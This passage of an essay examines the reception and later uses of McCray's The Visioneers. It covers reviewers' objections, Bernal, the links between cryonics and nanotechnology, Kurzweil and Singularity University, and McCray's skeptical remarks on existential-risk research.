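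Doherty was well disposed to the subject, having read *Omni* as a child and discovered the L5 Society through Timothy Leary's books. He thought McCray was no "true believer" but did too little to complicate what his characters believed. O'Neill said he wanted to be free of "boundaries and regimentation", but people in an early colony would have lived within far narrower limits than any the Club of Rome wanted for the Earth. Doherty was surprised that McCray hadn't noted this.

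It is a good objection, and McCray had the material to make it. In *California Dreamin'* he describes the colonies as enclosed ecological systems that would depend on engineering and feedback controls. Somebody would have to manage the air, the water and the number of inhabitants, which is close to what O'Neill feared governments would do on Earth. O'Neill's defenders can answer that settlers would choose their colony and could later build another, but that would do little for the first 10,000 settlers. The objection doesn't rely on hindsight either, since Rogerson called the colonies claustrophobic in 1979 and predicted that they would end up as derelict tower blocks in space, covered in their last inhabitants' graffiti.

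Mody and Doherty had opposite opinions of *Limits*. Mody thought the world now faced "genuinely alarming" limits, while Doherty mocked the report as an order to settle for less. Both thought McCray did not challenge his main characters' ideas enough, and the complaint is more convincing because two reviewers who disagreed about *Limits* both made it.

McCray was harder on the visioneers' politics. Doherty noticed that the book shows both campaigns needing help from government and big business, however entrepreneurial their leaders wanted to be. By the Reagan years, many L5 members welcomed military spending as a way to open up space. Doherty says McCray doesn't make much of this, but it is awkward for people who had hoped to escape governments.

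He was cooler still about Drexler's return to public life. In *The Once & Future Nano King*, a November 2013 post on his blog, McCray compared Drexler to a Communist Party member who falls from favour, disappears and comes back after "political rehabilitation". Drexler was by then a visitor at Oxford, and McCray asked what could be more Establishment than that. In his new book, *Radical Abundance*, Drexler had also replaced the word "nanotechnology" with "atomically precise manufacturing". McCray thought this was shrewd, since manufacturing suggests jobs, but said that at its core the idea went back to the old programme of building things atom by atom, and that people who try to reinvent themselves often "end up singing the same songs".

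The joke is partly at the expense of the scientists who had excluded Drexler, since they are the party in the comparison. McCray also repeated that Drexler avoided the image of the nanobot, which others had popularized. He admitted that he had only skimmed *Radical Abundance* so far, but what he wrote is still hardly an homage.

### Participants and futurists

Stewart Brand, who had promoted O'Neill's colonies and later joined Foresight's board, endorsed the book on its back cover. He admits to having been "a cheerleader for the grand schemes recounted in this book" and calls the book accurate, thorough and insightful. Brand knew many of the events at first hand, so his judgment that the book is accurate carries some weight. But he is also one of the more appealing figures in the story, and could be expected to like a sympathetic account.

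The cover also carries endorsements from two professional futurists. Paul Saffo drew the lesson that even failures can lead to unintended successes if people aim high enough. Peter Bishop thought McCray had used most of the available sources and interviewed many of the main participants, and called the result "a major contribution". The endorsements show that McCray had not offended these futurists, but publishers choose favourable endorsements to sell books, so they can't show whether he was fair to O'Neill and Drexler.

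Publicity could also make a review look like an endorsement. The German bookseller Schweitzer Online quotes Mody calling McCray's argument about the technological ecosystem "compelling". The quotation stops just before Mody's complaint that McCray applied it asymmetrically.

Brusso, who reviewed the book for the National Space Society, had no criticisms. She praised McCray for capturing the energy of O'Neill's movement and hoped that readers would look forward to a new wave of visioneers. She also called *Limits* "infamous" and its recommendations bleak, so she was unlikely to object to McCray's treatment of the Club of Rome.

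Keith Henson's reaction is harder to interpret. He reposted Mody's review under the subject line "For your amusement" without commenting on it or the book. He may have been amused by the review's description of him and Carolyn Henson as livestock farmers and Tolkien enthusiasts who later drifted into supporting missile defence and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them.

Neither Drexler nor Peterson is known to have published a response to *The Visioneers*. *A bird's-eye view of half a century of nanotechnology*, a Foresight Institute post, reviews Drexler's books and his quarrel with Smalley. It was an obvious place to mention McCray, but it relied on an article by Phil Bowermaster and did not mention *The Visioneers*.

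## How have later histories of transhumanism and existential risk used the book?

The known uses are few. Some scholars borrowed the word "visioneer", a Swedish researcher drew on McCray's argument about limits, and McCray has reused the material himself. *The Visioneers* came out before *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that advanced AI could threaten human survival. A wide public debate followed, so McCray could offer only a prehistory of it.

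Most of that prehistory concerns transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death.

### Bernal's three enemies

McCray found an early version of nearly the whole programme in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, a short 1929 book by J. D. Bernal, an Irish crystallographer and committed Marxist. Bernal named three enemies of the rational soul. The World meant the Earth's limited resources and unpredictable environment. People would escape it in ships with solar sails and live in free-floating spheres in space, built from new materials with a planned "molecular architecture". The Flesh meant the body. Surgeons would replace organs with machines, scientists would alter human heredity, and people would eventually preserve their memories in the machines they had joined. The Devil meant human desires, fears and stupidities, which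 Bernal thought would be harder to defeat.

In *Worldly Devils*, a 2015 post on his blog, McCray recalls drafting an opening for *The Visioneers* in 2008 that was about Bernal and began with the newspaper headline "No more sex!" He later dropped that opening but kept Bernal in the book. Doherty called the book's discussion of him "revelatory" and thought Bernal sounded like the inventor of transhumanism.

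Bernal's spheres resemble O'Neill's colonies, but the resemblance alone can't show that O'Neill got the idea from him. The physicist Richard Feynman's influence is also hard to establish from McCray's work. In a 1959 talk, Feynman described building things at close to the scale of atoms. Doherty reports that in the book the visioneers revived such forgotten ideas independently, whereas in *California Dreamin'* McCray wrote that Feynman's talk helped to inspire Drexler.

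### Cryonics and nanotechnology

McCray has better evidence for the link between nanotechnology and cryonics because he can name the people and publications that connected them. He presents this evidence most fully in *California Dreamin'*.

In January 1967 the Cryonics Society of California froze James Bedford, a 73-year-old former psychology professor, in the hope that future doctors could revive him. The society had a few hundred members and soon announced plans for a storage facility for twenty people. In 1972 Fred Chamberlain, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and his partner Linda published a manual on freezing people. They then founded Alcor, which became a leading cryonics organisation. Advocates drew hope from the rapid progress of medicine and spaceflight, but at first they could barely explain how anyone would repair a frozen body.

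Cryonicists saw nanotechnology as a possible way to revive frozen people. Alcor's newsletter suggested "molecular engineering" for this purpose two years before Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, which has a chapter on the subject. Drexler spoke at cryonics conferences and asked people interested in life extension to comment on drafts of the book. The physicist Gerald Feinberg and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky advocated cryonics and served on the Foresight Institute's board. A Silicon Valley newspaper later profiled local cryonics enthusiasts as "nerds on ice". Some of them worked on Xanadu, a hypertext project that Drexler advised.

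The connection hurt Drexler's reputation among academic scientists. In the book, McCray quotes a critic named Barth, who told the journal *Science* that "you might as well call it nanoreligion". Doherty also thought the association with frozen bodies might have made it harder for scientists and industry to take nanotechnology seriously.

This part of McCray's work is probably the most directly useful to a historian of transhumanism. It shows how one small movement adopted another's technology to solve its own problem. It doesn't show that cryonics shaped Drexler's machines, which he had begun to design for manufacturing in general.

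### Kurzweil and the Singularity

The Singularity is a predicted period when technology changes so fast that human life becomes unrecognisable. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described it in *Omni* in 1983. According to the Science History Institute's review, McCray traces the magazine's ideals forward to Elon Musk and to the transhumanism of Ray Kurzweil. Doherty reports that McCray says at the end of the book that transhumanism and the Singularity grew out of the belief, shared by O'Neill and Drexler, that no limits in space or matter could hold back human progress.

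Kurzweil easily met the engineering requirement. McCray (2013) recounts in *Brain Building?* that Kurzweil programmed a computer to compose music and, while still a student, developed software that matched applicants to colleges. His machines that read print aloud for blind people made him nationally known. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that people would merge with their machines and that microscopic robots would enhance their bodies and brains.

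McCray also saw something quasi-spiritual in Kurzweil's ideas and described transhumanist scenarios as "secular millenarianism". Millenarians expect God to transform the world in a coming age, and McCray thought transhumanists expected much the same from engineering.

He also mentions Singularity University, which Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize, announced in 2009. Google helped pay for it, and it was based at NASA's Ames Research Center, where O'Neill had worked on his colonies. McCray took this as a sign of past and future visioneering coming together. Diamandis is better evidence of continuity than the shared location. His foundation awarded *SpaceShipOne* its $10 million prize, and Cooper names Diamandis's asteroid-mining company, Planetary Resources, among the private ventures that O'Neill's community helped inspire.

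### Two borrowings

*Next generation screens* (Pargman, 2016), a page from the research blog of Daniel Pargman, who studies computing and sustainability, is the clearest example of someone using the book to explain the Singularity. Pargman read *The Visioneers* together with Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and *Apocalyptic AI*, in which the religion scholar Robert Geraci describes how hopes of uploading human minds into computers resemble Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Pargman called the Singularity a fairy tale and "rapture for techno-nerds", and he approached Kurzweil under the motto "Know thy enemy".

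Drawing on McCray, he called the visioneers the intellectual forebears of Kurzweil and other believers in the Singularity, and he praised McCray for tracing "the ideas behind the ideas". He was most interested in McCray's argument about limits.

Pargman didn't argue for the connection at length, but the passages he quoted support it, at least for Drexler. In one, Kurzweil responds to the objection that much longer lives would lead to overpopulation and exhaust the Earth's resources. He says the critics have forgotten the wealth that nanotechnology and powerful AI would create, which is essentially Drexler's answer to *The Limits to Growth* with AI added. Another passage, from McCray's own book, describes Robert Frosch, the head of NASA in the late 1970s, proposing self-replicating machines in space as a way around the limits to growth. Frosch made this proposal before Drexler published his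 first paper on molecular engineering.

Pargman was more critical than McCray of where these ideas led, but he didn't accuse McCray of treating them too leniently. He quoted McCray's observation, near the end of the book, that someone who fell asleep over *The Limits to Growth* in 1972 would find today's headlines "eerily familiar". McCray expected new warnings of scarcity to produce new visioneers. Pargman was then helping to organise a workshop on computing within limits, and this expectation gave him a reason to study the optimists he disagreed with.

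*A Brief History of a Short Hype* applies McCray's word "visioneer" to Kurzweil, but focuses less on his intellectual ancestry than on his backing, which came from his own and other companies, private investors and enthusiasts with political connections. This approach would help a historian explain why some visions of the future attract money. It is less helpful for Pargman's question of why these particular people found the idea of limits so intolerable.

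### McCray's harsher version

McCray reused passages from *The Visioneers* in *Silicon Valley's Bonfire of the Vainglorious* (McCray, 2017), a review of two books about Silicon Valley for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. He also finally used the opening about Bernal there. The review's tone is very different from the book's.

He divides the people around transhumanism into three groups. The "cooks" want to extend life through chemistry, genetics and medicine. The "coders" want to copy the mind and leave the body behind. The "conned" believe the promises, and he includes one of the writers under review among them. He argues that Bernal and the biologist Julian Huxley had imagined changes that might benefit society as a whole, whereas the Californians who took up transhumanism in the late 1980s cared mainly about perfecting themselves.

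McCray is harshest about Singularity University. In an earlier article, he had mentioned its programmes while arguing that visioneers could play an increasingly important role in building future technology. By 2017 he was mocking it for charging executives $12,000 or more for a week. He thought they would learn more from a few community college classes, where someone might warn them against treating the steady improvement of computer chips as a model for all technology.

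In the essay, McCray criticises the people who came after O'Neill and Drexler, but not the two men themselves. He had already begun to criticise these successors in the book. In a passage that Pargman quotes, McCray contrasts O'Neill's first followers, who were drawn to social experiments and communal living, with the "relentlessly capitalistic" private space companies of the twenty-first century.

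McCray's own research shows that the contrast between generous founders and selfish heirs is too simple. The Californian cryonics groups of the late 1960s and early 1970s were already offering individuals a chance to escape death for up to $20,000. In the L5 Society's early years, Keith Henson told a newspaper, "I'm going to become a billionaire." Money and self-preservation were present from the start, but by 2017 the scale had changed. McCray notes that Google had put hundreds of millions of dollars into Calico, a company that studies ageing, and that the investor Peter Thiel had influence in the White House.

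McCray's main practical objection is that expensive projects to defeat death may crowd out simpler ways to help people live longer, such as clean water and universal health care. These projects may divert attention, and he cites two colleagues who worry that press coverage leads young engineers towards the wrong problems. But he doesn't show that investors would otherwise have paid for sanitation, and much of what he wants depends on governments rather than companies like Google.

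### Existential risk

In the same essay McCray briefly discusses existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He writes that Musk and other celebrities made headlines with their fears about AI, and that their interest created a "cottage industry" of research groups, partly funded by technology companies. He suggests that a cynic might call the enterprise "a self-licking ice cream cone", something that exists to keep itself going. He would rather executives worried about the "natural stupidity" damaging civil society now.

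The chronology doesn't support McCray's account. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005, and the Californian group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began in 2000, years before Musk's best-known warnings about AI in 2014. Celebrity money helped expand a field that already existed. McCray also doesn't examine any of the arguments that the danger is real, so his complaint about funding doesn't settle whether it is.

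McCray had come close to a better account in his 2013 post about Drexler's return to public life, where he reported that Drexler had been at Oxford since 2011, in a programme on the impacts of future technology. Bostrom directed that programme, but McCray doesn't mention him in the post. Drexler's presence there was a direct personal link between the nanotechnology movement and the academic study of existential risk. He was an obvious person to connect the two because he had written about the dangers of his proposed machines, as well as their benefits, since *Engines of Creation*.

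McCray's category of "visioneer" may have made the link harder to see. It excludes Jay Forrester and researchers who warn about AI for the same reason, although many of those researchers also hope for a future of great abundance. A history of existential risk has to include people who are both enthusiastic about a technology and afraid of it.

The physicist Richard Jones discusses some of this history, without mentioning McCray, in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, on his blog Soft Machines. The post reviews Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025), a hostile book about the beliefs of Silicon Valley's billionaires, but Jones also draws on his own experience. In 2005 he spoke at a Foresight weekend in San Francisco, where he met Drexler and other leading transhumanists among a crowd of dot-com millionaires, senior military-industrial figures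 and "the odd congressman". He goes on to discuss the rationalists, a community that formed around blogs such as Less Wrong and began to explore how the Singularity might go badly.

Jones thinks the beliefs that came out of that world are "frankly unhinged", and that there has been almost no progress towards Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. He is much gentler about Drexler himself, whom he calls "interestingly wrong" and disagrees with on many scientific points. He thinks American scientists treated Drexler unfairly, and he credits him with seeing early that living cells prove complex molecular machines are possible.
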